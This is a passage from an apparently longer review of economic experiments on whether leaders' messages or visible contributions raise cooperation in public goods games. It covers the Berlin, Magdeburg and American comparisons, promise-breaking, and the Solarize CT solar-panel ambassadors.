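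The benefits of chat wore off between conversations. Contributions fell from 9.3 tokens in the first round to 7.8 in the third, then recovered to 9.4 after the second chat. They fell again to 6.9 in the sixth round and recovered to 9.0 after the third chat. Some players seem to have exploited the schedule by free riding just before a chat in which they could persuade the others to keep cooperating. One switched from giving 10 tokens to giving nothing, then begged the others to believe it was a typing error. A single message from the leader had a steadier effect in the experiment by Koukoumelis and colleagues, perhaps because players could not count on a later conversation to restore cooperation.

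*Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004), a closer analysis of the same data, found that the numbers did affect individual groups. The best groups that exchanged numbers gave more than the best groups without communication, and the worst groups that exchanged them gave less than the worst groups without communication. Some players used the numbers to coordinate, while others announced high contributions to mislead the rest. Each extra token in a group's average gap between announced and actual contributions in the first four rounds was associated with giving about 0.95 fewer tokens per person in rounds five to nine. Untrustworthy groups might have given less anyway, so the false announcements may not have caused all of that difference.

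Bochet and Putterman then tested whether adding promises would raise contributions. After exchanging numbers, each player could send the statement "I promise to contribute" with an amount filled in. This did not significantly raise contributions in the ordinary game. Promises raised contributions significantly only when players could also pay to reduce one another's earnings, and players used that power against people who broke promises. The result may understate the effect of promises, because the instructions stated that players could still enter a different amount, which drew chuckles or raised eyebrows in every session.

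In a conversation, people can explain the game to one another, agree on a plan, appeal to morality and judge who seems trustworthy, which they can't do by entering a number in a form. The numbers in this experiment were also weaker than a leader's recommendation because they described only what each person might give, and a group could have four different numbers on the screen at once. A leader's recommendation gives the group a single proposal, which may be why bare numbers from human leaders worked in Levy and colleagues' study.

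Complete sentences do not guarantee success either. In *Leadership Styles and Free-Riding*, by Boulu-Reshef, Holt and Thomas-Hunt, leaders chose from nine preset messages, written in either a collegial or a top-down style. The published article from this project, *The impact of leader communication on free-riding* (2020), calls these styles empowering and directive.

Each group had a leader and four followers, who played 16 rounds with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.4. The leader had no tokens to contribute but received half a token for every token the followers gave. In two of the four versions, followers could also chat privately with the leader, but not with one another. Ten groups played each version, and the table shows the average contribution out of 10.

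| | Collegial messages | Top-down messages |
|---|---|---|
| Preset messages only | 4.06 | 2.44 |
| Preset messages and private chat | 5.57 | 6.35 |

With preset messages alone, groups gave more under collegial leaders, but with private chat they gave more under top-down leaders. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that top-down leaders used the chats more effectively to motivate followers and coordinate their contributions. Chat made a larger difference than leadership style, raising contributions by 1.5 tokens under collegial leaders and by 3.9 under top-down ones.

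The experiment had no leaderless version, so it cannot show whether the preset messages helped. They did not prevent the usual decline, as contributions without chat started at 40% or less and ended at 10%. Contributions were about 1.1 tokens lower with negative messages from top-down leaders than with neutral ones. This does not show that criticism lowers contributions, because low contributions may have prompted the criticism. Some of the preset messages were meant for use after contributions had fallen.

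The leader's position may also have weakened the messages. These leaders profited from every contribution and could not make one themselves, so their calls for everyone to give did not imply that they would share the cost. In the experiment by Koukoumelis and colleagues, the leader stood to lose as much by contributing as anyone else. This difference could help explain why some leaders' words had so much more effect, though no experiment here varies it alone.

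### A norm or a shared expectation?

In the 2009 version of their paper, Koukoumelis and colleagues offered two explanations for their result and noted that both could be true. A message may activate a norm that people already hold, such as doing what is best for the group or doing one's part when everyone else does. Or it may create a shared expectation. Followers who want to cooperate if the others do may read the message, conclude that the others will now give, and give too. In the revised version, the researchers favor the second explanation.

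The contribution tables that Fischbacher and Gächter collected, which list how much a person would give at each average contribution by the others, help explain the difference. If a message changes only expectations, the follower gives the amount already listed for a higher average. If it activates a norm, the listed amounts themselves rise, and the follower gives more even without expecting more from anyone else.

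These tables allow a rough test of whether messages do more than raise expectations. On the average table from Zurich, a person who is certain that the others will give everything gives only about 47% of his or her own tokens. With a leader's message, people in the one-shot game gave 58%, although some must have doubted that everyone would cooperate. Without a message they gave only 28%, so they were not unusually generous to begin with. This suggests that the messages did more than raise expectations. But the two groups of students may have differed in other ways, and expectations matter more in real play than the tables imply.

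Messages may also have made the game easier to understand. Participants had to answer questions about the rules before they started, but they could do so without noticing that everyone earns most when all give everything. All eight messages in the one-shot game included a calculation of earnings. Better understanding alone would not make a selfish person contribute, though it could help people who already wanted the group to do well.

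In the dictator game, one person divides money with someone who has no say, so there are no other contributions to predict. Babin and Chauhan report that human advice raised giving by 8% in this game. A shared expectation about others' contributions cannot explain that increase.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (2026) found no such effect. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with another person or with ChatGPT, but neither kind of conversation changed how much people gave. The effects could have canceled out, however, if some advisers argued for giving and others for keeping the money.

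Norms and expectations probably both matter. Møller and colleagues cite research by Szekely and colleagues on a similar game, in which people gave more when they expected others to give and also when they thought others believed they should. A leader who writes "we should all give 25" can affect both beliefs.

None of these experiments cleanly separates the two explanations for the effect of a leader's words. To separate them, researchers could ask followers, after they read the message, what they expect the others to give, as Gächter and Renner did in their experiment with leaders who gave first. If followers then gave more than leaderless players with the same expectations, the message must have done something besides raising expectations. Researchers could then send some groups only the calculation and others only the moral appeal, to test whether the message set a norm or helped followers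 understand the game.

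## Direct comparisons of words and deeds

Free-text messages raised contributions about three times as much as leading by deeds did, but those results came from different experiments. Three experiments compared words, deeds and a baseline without a leader in the same game, with conflicting results. In Berlin, words and deeds raised contributions by similar amounts. In Magdeburg, deeds raised contributions but words had little effect. In an American experiment, neither had a detectable effect in the standard public goods game, although both worked well when the experimenters changed the payoffs.

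Pogrebna and colleagues ran the Berlin experiment, and Dannenberg ran the one in Magdeburg. The American experiment took place at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Dallas. The table shows the experiments' designs and results in the standard game, with average contributions as a percentage of what each person could give.

| | Berlin | Magdeburg | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 3 | 4 | 6 |
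| Marginal per capita return | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Possible contributions | €0 or €10 | 0 to 25 tokens | 0 to 9 units |
| Rounds | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Groups | 8 per version | 10 without a leader, 10 with deeds | 8 without a leader, 16 with deeds, 16 with words |
| Leader | Random member, redrawn every round | Random member, or members' own choice | Best scorer in a quiz, for the whole game |
| Leader's words | Announcement of own contribution | Pledge of own contribution | Private recommendation to each follower |
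| Contributions without a leader | 33% | 35% | 68% |
| Contributions with deeds | 57% | 52% | 74% |
| Contributions with words | 62% | Small effect | 74% |

### Announcing €10 or giving it

Pogrebna and colleagues put 72 people, most of them students, into groups of three that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone received €10 and had to give all of it or nothing. Each gift returned two thirds of its value to every member, including the giver, so giving €10 cost the giver €3.33 and paid each of the other two €6.67. Everyone earned €10 if nobody gave and €20 if all three did.

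Leaders who used words pressed a button to announce a plan to give €0 or €10, and then all three members chose at the same time. The computer drew a new leader every round. After each round, everyone saw any announcement and what each member had given, listed under the letters A, B and C. Followers could check an announcement only after acting on it, but they could then remember who had made it.

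The all-or-nothing rule also served this purpose, because a leader who announces €10 and gives nothing has plainly broken a promise, while one who gives €5 has arguably kept half of it.

Groups without a leader gave an average of €10.00 per round, out of a possible €30. Groups gave about €17.13 when the leader gave first (deeds) and €18.67 when the leader made an announcement (words). With deeds, the leader gave €5.13 and each follower €6.00. With words, the leader gave €4.25 and each follower €7.21. The two followers together gave €2.42 more with words than with deeds, while the leader gave €0.88 less, so the group gave €1.54 more in total. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

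People gave €3.33 without a leader. Followers accounted for about three quarters of the increase over that amount with leading by deeds, and nearly nine tenths with leading by words.

Followers may have given more after words simply because the amounts announced were higher than the amounts given. Leaders who made announcements named €8.06 on average, while leaders who had to give first gave only €5.13. Followers heard an announcement of €10 in 81% of rounds but saw a gift of €10 in only 51%.

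A promise seems to have influenced group members less than a gift did. In Pogrebna and colleagues' estimates, a gift from the leader multiplied the odds that a group member would give by about six, and an announcement of €10 multiplied them by about 2.7. Both figures are probably too high, because the estimates also include the leaders' own decisions, which always match the leaders' gifts. If the ranking is right, leaders used the weaker option more often because promises cost them nothing.

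Neither kind of leadership raised contributions at the start. The next table gives average contributions per person in euros and shows that leadership mainly slowed the decline.

| Rounds | No leader | Deeds | Words | Leaders' announcements | What those leaders gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 6.11 | 6.53 | 6.53 | 7.71 | 3.13 |
| 7–14 | 2.60 | 5.47 | 7.03 | 8.59 | 5.47 |
| 15–20 | 1.52 | 5.21 | 4.86 | 7.71 | 3.75 |

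Followers gave more when leaders led by words than by deeds only in the middle of the game. After announcements, followers gave €8.23 in the first six rounds but €5.42 in the last six. When leaders led by deeds, giving fell much less, from €6.98 to €5.63. The ranking could therefore have been different in a shorter or longer game.

The reported tests also overstate how certain these results are. Each version had only eight groups, but the standard errors are calculated as if each group's results in the 20 rounds were independent, giving 160 observations per version. If each group had repeated the same result every round, the correct standard errors would be √20, or about 4.5, times as large. They would be €4.6 for the €8.7 gain per group from words and €4.7 for the €7.1 gain from deeds.

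The right correction is probably smaller. If the standard errors were twice as large as reported, both gains over the baseline would still be clear. But there would be only weak evidence that followers gave more after words than after deeds, or that words were ahead in rounds 7 to 14. So the experiment gives reasonable evidence that both kinds of leadership helped, but little about which helped more.

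### Broken announcements

Leaders gave something other than what they had announced in 63 of 160 rounds, or 39%. In 62 of these rounds, the leader announced €10 and gave nothing. In the other, the leader announced €0 and gave €10.

The 39% figure makes leaders look more reliable than they were, because it counts those who announced nothing and gave nothing as keeping their word. The average announcement implies that leaders promised €10 in 129 rounds. They broke 62 of those promises, or 48%.

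The averages imply that leaders broke at least 22 of 37 promises in the first six rounds, 20 of 55 in the next eight, and 19 of 37 in the last six. Pogrebna and colleagues suggest that people did not at first expect to lead often, then tried to repair their reputations, and finally exploited the trust they had regained. They also allow that the leaders may have behaved irrationally.

People differed greatly in honesty. Of the 24 people who took turns leading with words, 14 broke their announcements less than half the time, four exactly half the time and six more often. Six people gave nothing in any round, though all six announced €10 in at least half of the rounds they led, and two did so every time.

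A leader who broke a promise to give earned €3.33 more in that round than by keeping it. If both followers believed the promise and gave, the leader earned €23.33 instead of €20, and each follower earned €13.33, still more than if nobody had given.

Over the whole game, leaders earned an average of €18.21 per round with words and €16.33 with deeds, mainly because followers gave more in response to words. The extra €2.42 from followers brought a leader about €1.61, while giving €0.88 less saved the leader only about €0.29.

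Followers earned about the same with words (€15.23) as with deeds (€15.45), and more than people earned without a leader (€13.33). Since everyone took turns leading, someone deceived by a leader in one round could profit from their own announcement in another. A permanent leader who broke promises at this rate would have kept the advantage, and followers might have tolerated it less.

After a round in which the leader's announcement proved false, the odds that a member would give fell by more than half, even though the computer had drawn a new leader. Whether the previous leader had given money made no clear difference once the estimates accounted for the false announcement. Followers seem to have objected more to the deception than to the leader's failure to give.

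Pogrebna and colleagues conclude that a false announcement damages trust in later leaders as well as in the person who made it. That may be right, but the computer drew the leader from only three people, so about a third of the time the new leader was the person who had made the false announcement. Part of the drop in trust could reflect distrust of that person.

Individual reputations did matter, as followers gave more to leaders who had gone back on fewer announcements, even after an adjustment for how late in the game it was. But leaders may be more likely to break promises in groups that already cooperate poorly, so this relationship doesn't show how much damage the broken promises caused.

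By contrast, followers who saw deeds were more likely to give if the previous leader had given nothing. Pogrebna and colleagues think these followers were trying to help the group recover from a bad example. There were only eight groups, so it is hard to know whether this would happen again.

### Pledges and gifts in Magdeburg

Dannenberg used a game with the same basic payoffs as the free-text experiment by Koukoumelis and colleagues. Leaders who used words could only pledge a contribution. They could not explain the game or urge the others to take part.

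Compared with having no leader, pledges had only small effects, while deeds significantly raised contributions. In the Magdeburg data from Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled analysis, average contributions rose from 34.9% of the tokens (8.7 tokens) without a leader to 51.9% (13.0 tokens) with a leader who led by deeds.

Leaders gave 61.0% and followers 48.8%. Followers gave 14 points more than people in the leaderless groups, so most of the increase came from them. They gave 80% as much as their leaders, close to the figure of about 79% in Eichenseer's (2023) meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*. Unusually, followers in Berlin gave more than leaders even when leaders led by deeds. Pogrebna and colleagues attribute this to the all-or-nothing rule, which kept followers from giving slightly less than a generous leader.

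Dannenberg also let players choose whether to lead and, if so, how. Leading by deeds again raised contributions, while leading by words again had only small effects. But few people chose to lead by deeds. Most either chose words or did not want to lead.

The earnings help explain why. As in the pooled data, appointed leaders in Magdeburg earned about as much as people without a leader, but roughly 3 tokens per round less than their followers. A group can therefore benefit from a leader while each member waits for someone else to volunteer. Leading by words avoids this problem because the leader can still keep every token.

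Dannenberg separates two reasons why people who lead by deeds give more than others. One is an institutional effect, in which the role itself makes people more generous. Appointed leaders in Magdeburg gave 61.0% of their tokens, while people in leaderless groups gave 34.9%. The leaders were chosen at random, so they should have been about as cooperative as anyone else to begin with. The 26-point gap is therefore a reasonable estimate of the role's effect, including any encouragement leaders later got from followers who gave in return.

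The other reason is a selection effect. People who choose to lead by deeds are particularly cooperative, so they would probably give more than average in any role. Comparing volunteers with ordinary group members would mix this effect with the effect of leading, and make leading by deeds look more effective than it would be if the leader were picked at random.

A group can gain from the institutional effect by requiring someone to go first, even if that person would not have volunteered. It gains from the selection effect only if enough cooperative people volunteer, and in Magdeburg few did.

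Volunteers also became scarcer over time in the Munich experiment in which some members had a higher return than others. Groups gave more when somebody volunteered to go first, but little when nobody did. Low-return members quickly became less willing to lead, and high-return members did not volunteer often enough to replace them. Allowing people to volunteer therefore raised average contributions only slightly.

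### The same kinds of leadership in two games

The American experiment had 480 participants. Half played a standard public goods game, and the rest played a weakest-link game, in which each person's earnings depend on their own contribution and the lowest contribution in the group. In both games, people played in fixed groups of six for 20 rounds and could contribute up to 9 units.

The leader was the group member with the best score on ten trivia questions. The experimenters hoped followers would see such a person as a legitimate leader. Leaders who used words sent each follower a private recommendation for how much to contribute, and then everyone chose their contributions at the same time.

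A weakest-link game gives selfish players a reason to cooperate. If the other five members contribute 9, the sixth does best by also contributing 9. But if one member contributes 3, anything the others give above 3 is wasted. Once all members contribute the same amount, none gains by changing their contribution alone, so the group can get stuck at any level, even though everyone earns the most when all contribute 9.

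| | Standard game: contribution | Standard game: earnings | Weakest-link game: contribution | Weakest-link game: earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 6.14 | $13.23 | 4.49 | $5.87 |
| Deeds | 6.67 | $14.13 | 7.15 | $13.83 |
| Words | 6.63 | $14.05 | 7.53 | $13.23 |

In the standard game, leaders gave 7.74 units when leading by deeds and 6.80 when leading by words, while followers gave 6.35 and 6.59 respectively. The differences between words and deeds were not significant, but they were in the same direction as in Berlin.

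Followers in the standard game contributed more after a leader's high gift or recommendation than after a low one, much as followers did in the Erfurt experiment. But these responses did not raise average contributions detectably above the baseline.

In the weakest-link game, both kinds of leadership clearly raised contributions, and average earnings more than doubled. Words and deeds did not differ significantly over the whole game (p = 0.82), though words may have had a small advantage at the start. In the first round, leaders who made recommendations suggested 8.00 units on average, while leaders who had to give first gave 6.60. First-round contributions were somewhat higher with words than in the baseline, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.07). Deeds had no detectable effect in that round (p = 0.95).

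Average contributions over the game were slightly higher when leaders used words, but earnings were slightly higher when they led by deeds. This can happen because anything a member contributes above the group's lowest contribution costs money and benefits no one. A group of six in which everyone contributes 7 earns more than one in which five contribute 8 and one contributes 4.

### Why the results differ

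The experiments' results on leading by deeds differ less than the three conclusions suggest. Leading by deeds raised contributions by 24 percentage points in Berlin, 17 in Magdeburg and about 6 in the American standard game. All three estimates are imprecise. In Magdeburg, a rough 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −5 to 39 points. Because this interval includes zero, Dannenberg's finding of a significant effect must rest on more than a simple comparison of the 20 group averages.

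For the American standard game, Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data give a range of about −4 to 14 points for the gain from deeds. The pooled gain, about 13 points, lies within both ranges. The American result therefore shows only that any gain from deeds was probably smaller than the best results elsewhere, not that deeds failed.

Leading by words raised contributions by 29 points in Berlin but had only small effects in Magdeburg. This difference is harder to explain, because both experiments used announcements and groups without a leader contributed almost the same amount in each.

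#### Room to improve

American groups had less to gain from a leader because they already gave 68% of what they had, and their contributions declined unusually little over 20 rounds. In Berlin, leaders made no difference in the first six rounds, when leaderless groups still gave 61%. The gains appeared only after contributions in those leaderless groups collapsed, and the American groups had no comparable collapse.

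The high return may explain why the American groups gave so much. A member who gave one unit lost only a sixth of it, compared with a third in Berlin and 0.6 in Magdeburg. Eisenkopf and Kölpin list the American return as 0.2, but the experimenters report it as 5/6, which fits the high contributions better.

The payoffs also seem to matter beyond their effect on the baseline. Deeds closed about 36% of the gap between the baseline and full contributions in Berlin, 26% in Magdeburg and 19% in the American standard game, but 59% in the American weakest-link game. Words closed 43% in Berlin, 17% in the American standard game and 67% in the weakest-link game.

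Leaderless groups gave about a third of their money in both Berlin and Magdeburg, so baseline giving also can't explain why leading by words worked in Berlin but not in Magdeburg.

#### How much one leader can change

A follower who sees the leader's deed or announcement learns about one of the two other members in Berlin, one of three in Magdeburg and one of five in the American experiment. This fits the gains from deeds, which were largest in Berlin and smallest in the American experiment. It also fits the pooled data, in which leaders helped most in groups of three and hardly at all in groups of six, although those data include the American experiment and so are not fully independent evidence.

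The higher return in Berlin may also have made an announcement more useful there. If two people gave everything and the third gave nothing, the two givers earned €13.33 each, more than the €10 they would have earned if nobody gave. A follower who trusted the leader could therefore expect to earn more than €10 by giving everything, whatever the other follower did. In Magdeburg, two people who gave everything while the others gave nothing would have earned 20 tokens each, less than the 25 they started with, so a follower needed to trust the leader and at least one other follower.

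This could matter to people willing to cooperate as long as they do not end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated, although a selfish person in Berlin would still earn €3.33 more by keeping the money. In Magdeburg, a pledge from one person was not enough to reassure such people.

The same calculation predicts that one leader's promise would also have helped in the American standard game, where two people giving everything would have earned 15 units each instead of 9. The experiment does not really test this prediction, because the leaders made recommendations rather than promises and the groups already gave a lot.

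#### The kind of message

Neither announcements nor recommendations worked consistently. Announcements worked in Berlin but not in Magdeburg. Recommendations did not detectably raise contributions in the standard American game, but they worked in the weakest-link game.

Private recommendations may be poorly suited to creating a shared expectation, because a follower who receives one does not know what the leader has told the others. Words still worked in the weakest-link game. Perhaps followers assumed that a sensible leader would recommend the same high number to everyone, because any low contribution would hurt the whole group, including the leader.

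How much the leader can say probably matters more. Koukoumelis and colleagues found large gains from free-text messages, whereas bare pledges did little in Magdeburg. The group size, tokens, return and number of rounds were the same, so differences in the payoffs cannot explain the contrast, but the participants and other details differed. Bochet and colleagues found a similar contrast between bare numbers and chat within one experiment.

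If bare pledges usually have little effect, the Berlin result is an exception. The all-or-nothing choice there may have made pledges more effective, because every positive announcement was a promise to give everything. Leaders in Magdeburg could pledge any number of tokens, and a modest pledge gives conditional cooperators little reason to give much.

#### Permanent and rotating leaders

Leaders rotated in the Berlin experiment but were permanent in the American one. In the pooled data on leading by deeds, groups with a permanent leader gave more than groups with rotating leaders. If permanence were the main reason for the different results, the American leaders should have done better.

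Rotating the leadership might nevertheless encourage leaders to make honest announcements. In Berlin, every member eventually took a turn as leader, so a person who broke a promise as leader risked hearing false promises as a follower. Leaders still broke nearly half of their promises to give, so any such effect was limited.

The method of choosing leaders also differed. Leaders chosen for high quiz scores might be more selfish than those chosen at random, or might feel they had earned the right to keep their money. The American results give little support to either idea, since leaders who gave first contributed 86% of what they had.

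#### What followers see afterward

After each round in Berlin, followers learned exactly what the leader had given. In the American standard game, they learned only the group's average, so a follower who had given 9 and saw an average of 7 could not tell whether the leader had followed the recommendation or ignored it.

Followers in Berlin gave less after false announcements and more to leaders with better records, which they could do only because they saw individual contributions. If they had not seen them, leaders might have broken their promises even more often, and followers could not have told honest leaders from dishonest ones. Followers in the American standard game lacked this information, which may have made leaders' words less effective there.

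The missing information would not have weakened deeds in the same way, because followers saw the leader's gift before they chose. Deeds also had little effect, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. In the weakest-link game, words worked even though followers saw only the lowest contribution each round. Followers in that game had less need to check whether the leader was sincere, because a leader who expected the others to comply had good reason to comply too.

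#### Too few groups

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The Berlin experiment had eight groups in each version, and the Magdeburg comparison between leading by deeds and having no leader had ten groups on each side. The American tests properly treated each group as one observation, but the baseline in each game had only eight groups.

These numbers are especially inadequate for comparing words with deeds, because two effective forms of leadership may differ from each other by much less than either differs from no leadership. If the true difference were 10 percentage points and group averages varied as much as they did in Magdeburg, an experiment would need about 87 groups for each kind of leadership to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four people per group, that is nearly 700 participants before adding a baseline.

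## Words backed by visible deeds

In the experiments in Berlin, Magdeburg and the United States, each leader had to use either words or deeds. A leader can also use both, for example by writing "we should all give 25" and then giving 25 where the followers can see it. Using both helps only if followers who have received one signal can still learn something from the other.

### Three combinations

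In the first combination, the leader sends a message and then contributes, and followers see the amount before they choose. In the second, the leader sends a message, everyone chooses at the same time, and followers learn afterward what the leader gave. In the third, the message contradicts the deed. For example, the leader calls for 25 tokens and gives 5. Followers may notice the contradiction before they choose or only later.

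Suppose four players have 25 tokens each and a return of 0.4. If followers will see the leader give 25, they learn nothing from the announcement "I will give 25" that they won't soon see. A recommendation can still change what they expect, because the leader's gift settles only one of the three contributions that a follower wants to predict. A follower who expected 8 tokens from each of the others expects an average of 13.7 once she knows that the leader will give 25. If she also believes that the other followers will obey a recommendation to give 25, she expects an average of 25.

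In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) call a related ability "social credibility." A leader has it if followers believe that conditions are favorable and that other followers will take the leader's advice. A public gift may strengthen the second belief, since each follower knows that the others saw it.

If followers already trust the announcement, they learn nothing new about the leader's contribution from seeing the gift, though some may feel more obliged to repay a gift than a promise.

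A leader can still have a reason to be honest when followers learn only afterward what the leader gave. A leader who recommends 25 tokens but gives nothing earns 15 more than by giving 25. The leader then loses 0.4 tokens for every token that followers withhold in later rounds, so the deception leaves the leader worse off if it reduces their later contributions by more than 37.5 tokens. Three followers who each give 5 tokens less for three rounds would withhold 45.

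This works only if followers learn what the leader gave, which they could not do in the American standard game. And in a game played only once, a selfish leader doesn't risk losing followers' contributions in later rounds.

### A statement followed by a gift

Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer (2024), in *Pre-election communication in public good games with endogenous leaders*, studied the first combination with 144 people in Potsdam, who played once in groups of four with 100 points each. Everyone wrote a statement about how they would act as leader and what they recommended to the others. The group members read the statements and then voted for a leader.

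Each person then decided what to give as leader and what to give as a follower of each of the other three, whose statements and contributions they could see. They found out who the leader was only at the end. The experimenters multiplied the group's contributions by 1.6. The leader chose how much of the result to keep, and the followers divided the rest equally.

Followers gave 67 points on average and responded mainly to the leader's contribution. For each extra point the leader gave, a follower gave about half a point more. Followers gave a further 9 points if the leader gave all 100, although the evidence for this increase was borderline (p = 0.075). By these estimates, each follower gave about 35 more points when the leader gave 100 than when the leader gave 50.

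The measured features of the statements explained only about 13% of the variation in followers' contributions. Adding the leader's contribution to the analysis raised this to 50%. Each mention of the group's potential earnings was associated with about 3 extra points from a follower when the analysis left out the leader's contribution, and with slightly fewer points when it was included. Neither association was clearly different from zero.

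The statements had more influence on the vote, which took place when participants had no other information to use. Candidates got more votes if they wrote more about fairness and the group's earnings. Participants therefore chose a leader based on the statements, then decided how much to give based on what the leader did.

Words may still matter when followers can see a deed. Bruttel and colleagues ran only one version of the experiment, with both statements and visible contributions, so nobody knows what followers would have given without the statements. The leader's contribution was also unusual because it did not have to cost the leader anything. A leader who put in 100 points could take out the resulting 160. The risk for followers was that the leader would keep too much of what the group earned.

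The size of a leader's contribution was only a partial guide to that risk. One of the researchers' two measures counted leaders as fair if they returned to each follower at least as much as followers had contributed on average. By this measure, the estimates imply that leaders who contributed everything were about as likely to be fair as leaders who contributed a little over half.

In statements without conditional words such as "if" or "would," each additional mention of fairness went with a 7 to 8 percentage point higher chance that the leader divided the money fairly. This held even after the researchers accounted for the leader's contribution. The statements therefore provided information that the contribution didn't, but followers gave no more to leaders who wrote about fairness.

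### When followers can check on the leader

In *Raising the price of talk*, Houser, Levy and colleagues (2014) appointed leaders who could suggest to their groups how much to contribute. They varied how easily the other members could find out what the leader did.

Leaders' suggestions encouraged cooperation in every version, even when others could not easily see the leader's actions. When the actions were easy to see, both leaders and followers were more likely to do what the leader had recommended. Groups also cooperated significantly more and earned more, and their members' contributions varied less.

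In a standard public goods game, higher contributions automatically raise earnings, so higher earnings are not separate evidence that transparency helps. The smaller variation is a separate benefit. If two people give 25 tokens and two give nothing, the givers earn 20 each and the free riders earn 45 each. If all four give 12.5, the project receives the same 50 tokens and everyone earns 32.5. Conditional cooperators are presumably more willing to keep contributing in the second group.

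Transparency could have worked by changing what leaders did, how much followers trusted them, or both. Leaders who know they are being watched have more reason to follow their own advice, and Vietnamese managers likewise gave more when their employees would see their contributions. Followers may also trust a recommendation more when they know the leader can't hide a low contribution. If followers learn the leader's contribution only after each round, the first round can help separate these explanations, because followers have not yet seen how the leader behaves and any extra giving must come from what they expect.

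Leaders may be dishonest even when followers can see what they give. In Berlin, leaders broke nearly half of their promises to give, even though followers found out after each round.

### A promise and a past action

A follower who can't see what the leader is giving now may know what the leader did before, though this record is weaker evidence than a binding contribution. Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, tested whether people benefit from having both the record and a message.

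The 240 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played three two-person games for ten rounds each, with a new partner every round. The game closest to a public goods game was the prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected, but a player always earned more by defecting, whatever the other did. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning a dollar.

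The other two games are the stag hunt, where a player does best by matching the partner's choice, and chicken, where a player does best by choosing the opposite.

One player, the sender, sent a message about whether he or she would cooperate. The other, the receiver, saw this message and what the sender had done in the previous round with a different partner. In half of the sessions, receivers also saw the sender's previous message, so they could tell whether the sender had lied. Duffy and Feltovich compared the results with those of their 2002 experiment, in which receivers had one signal or none. The table shows how often players cooperated, in percent.

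| What the receiver saw | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 22 | 61 | 54 |
| Message | 40 | 84 | 56 |
| Past action | 40 | 76 | 63 |
| Message and past action | 35 | 78 | 58 |
| Message, past action and previous message | 39 | 82 | 60 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, either signal alone nearly doubled cooperation, but adding the second did not raise it further, apparently because the two signals often conflicted. When they matched, results in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt were about as good as with a single signal, or better, but when they conflicted, results were about as poor as with no signals. In chicken, matching signals did not significantly change cooperation, probably because a receiver who expects the sender to cooperate earns more by defecting.

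The next table combines Duffy and Feltovich's counts for the prisoner's dilemma in the sessions where receivers could also detect lies.

| Sender's message | Sender's last action | Cases | Senders who cooperated | Receivers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will cooperate | Cooperated | 193 | 83% | 44% |
| Will cooperate | Defected | 146 | 14% | 27% |
| Will defect | Cooperated | 26 | 31% | 27% |
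| Will defect | Defected | 115 | 10% | 11% |

The signals conflicted in 172 of the 480 cases, usually because someone who had just defected promised to cooperate. Senders who made this promise cooperated 14% of the time, hardly more than the 10% among those who had defected and announced they would defect again. Yet receivers cooperated 27% of the time after the promise and 11% after the announcement, so some gave the promise too much weight.

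A promise was much more informative when the sender had cooperated in the previous round. Of those senders, 83% cooperated after promising to, compared with 31% after saying they would defect. The 31% comes from only 26 cases, but the difference suggests that a message can add information even when the receiver knows the sender's record.

These differences do not show that a sender could win over receivers just by making the two signals match. Cooperative people are more likely to have cooperated before and to promise to cooperate again, so the signals partly reflect what kind of person the sender is. Duffy and Feltovich adjusted for differences between people and found that when the signals conflicted, senders' messages predicted their behavior better than their past actions did. The counts in the table suggest the opposite, with 14% cooperating after a promise that conflicted with their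 record and 31% after a good record that conflicted with their message. It is therefore unclear which signal a receiver in this game should trust.

Being honest about defecting also seemed to help senders. Some senders who now promised to cooperate had made the same promise the previous time and defected, while others had defected after announcing that they would. Receivers cooperated with 17% of the liars and 43% of the honest defectors. The honest defectors also kept their new promise more often, with 26% cooperating, compared with 8% of the liars. But across all combinations of signals, Duffy and Feltovich could not establish that receivers used the previous messages.

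Senders told the truth somewhat more often when the next receiver could check whether they had. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64% of messages were true in these sessions, compared with 56% in the others. Some senders then took advantage of their good records. Those who had kept a promise to cooperate and then promised again kept their word about 85% of the time in earlier rounds, but only 70% in the last one.

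Other experiments show that the value of a second signal depends on how much people trust the first. Duffy and Feltovich describe one by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2005), in which advisers earned money when the listener guessed correctly. Advisers therefore had no reason to lie, and listeners generally believed them. Advice helped listeners who could already see what the adviser had done, but seeing this added little for listeners who already had the advice.

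In a repeated public goods game, by contrast, Rick Wilson and Jane Sell (1997) found that messages alone lowered contributions, as did information about past contributions alone. Groups given both contributed about as much as groups given neither. Duffy and Feltovich consider these results hard to compare with their own because Wilson and Sell's baseline groups received no feedback.

Recommendations may also work well enough alone that a visible gift is less necessary. Bruttel and colleagues cite Gerald Eisenkopf's *Words and Deeds* (2020) among the experiments in which simple recommendations largely replaced leading by example. But even if the two methods work about equally well separately, they may work better together, because a recommendation states what everyone should give and a gift shows what the leader has given.

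### Solar panels in Connecticut

From 2012 to 2015, a program called Solarize CT offered residents of Connecticut towns a group price for rooftop solar panels. A volunteer ambassador in each town encouraged others to take part. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues) compares ambassadors who had panels installed through the program with those who had not. All of them promoted the program, so the comparison is between words backed by a deed and words alone.

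The published version (2018) covers 58 towns and reports that ambassadors who installed panels recruited 62.8% more residents than those who did not. A near-final draft covered 56 towns and put the difference at 38%, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

The researchers started from the idea that actions show what people really believe. Someone who eats a wild mushroom probably believes it is safe, whereas someone who only says it is safe may be lying or mistaken. Likewise, an ambassador who buys panels gives neighbors a reason to think he or she considers the panels a good deal.

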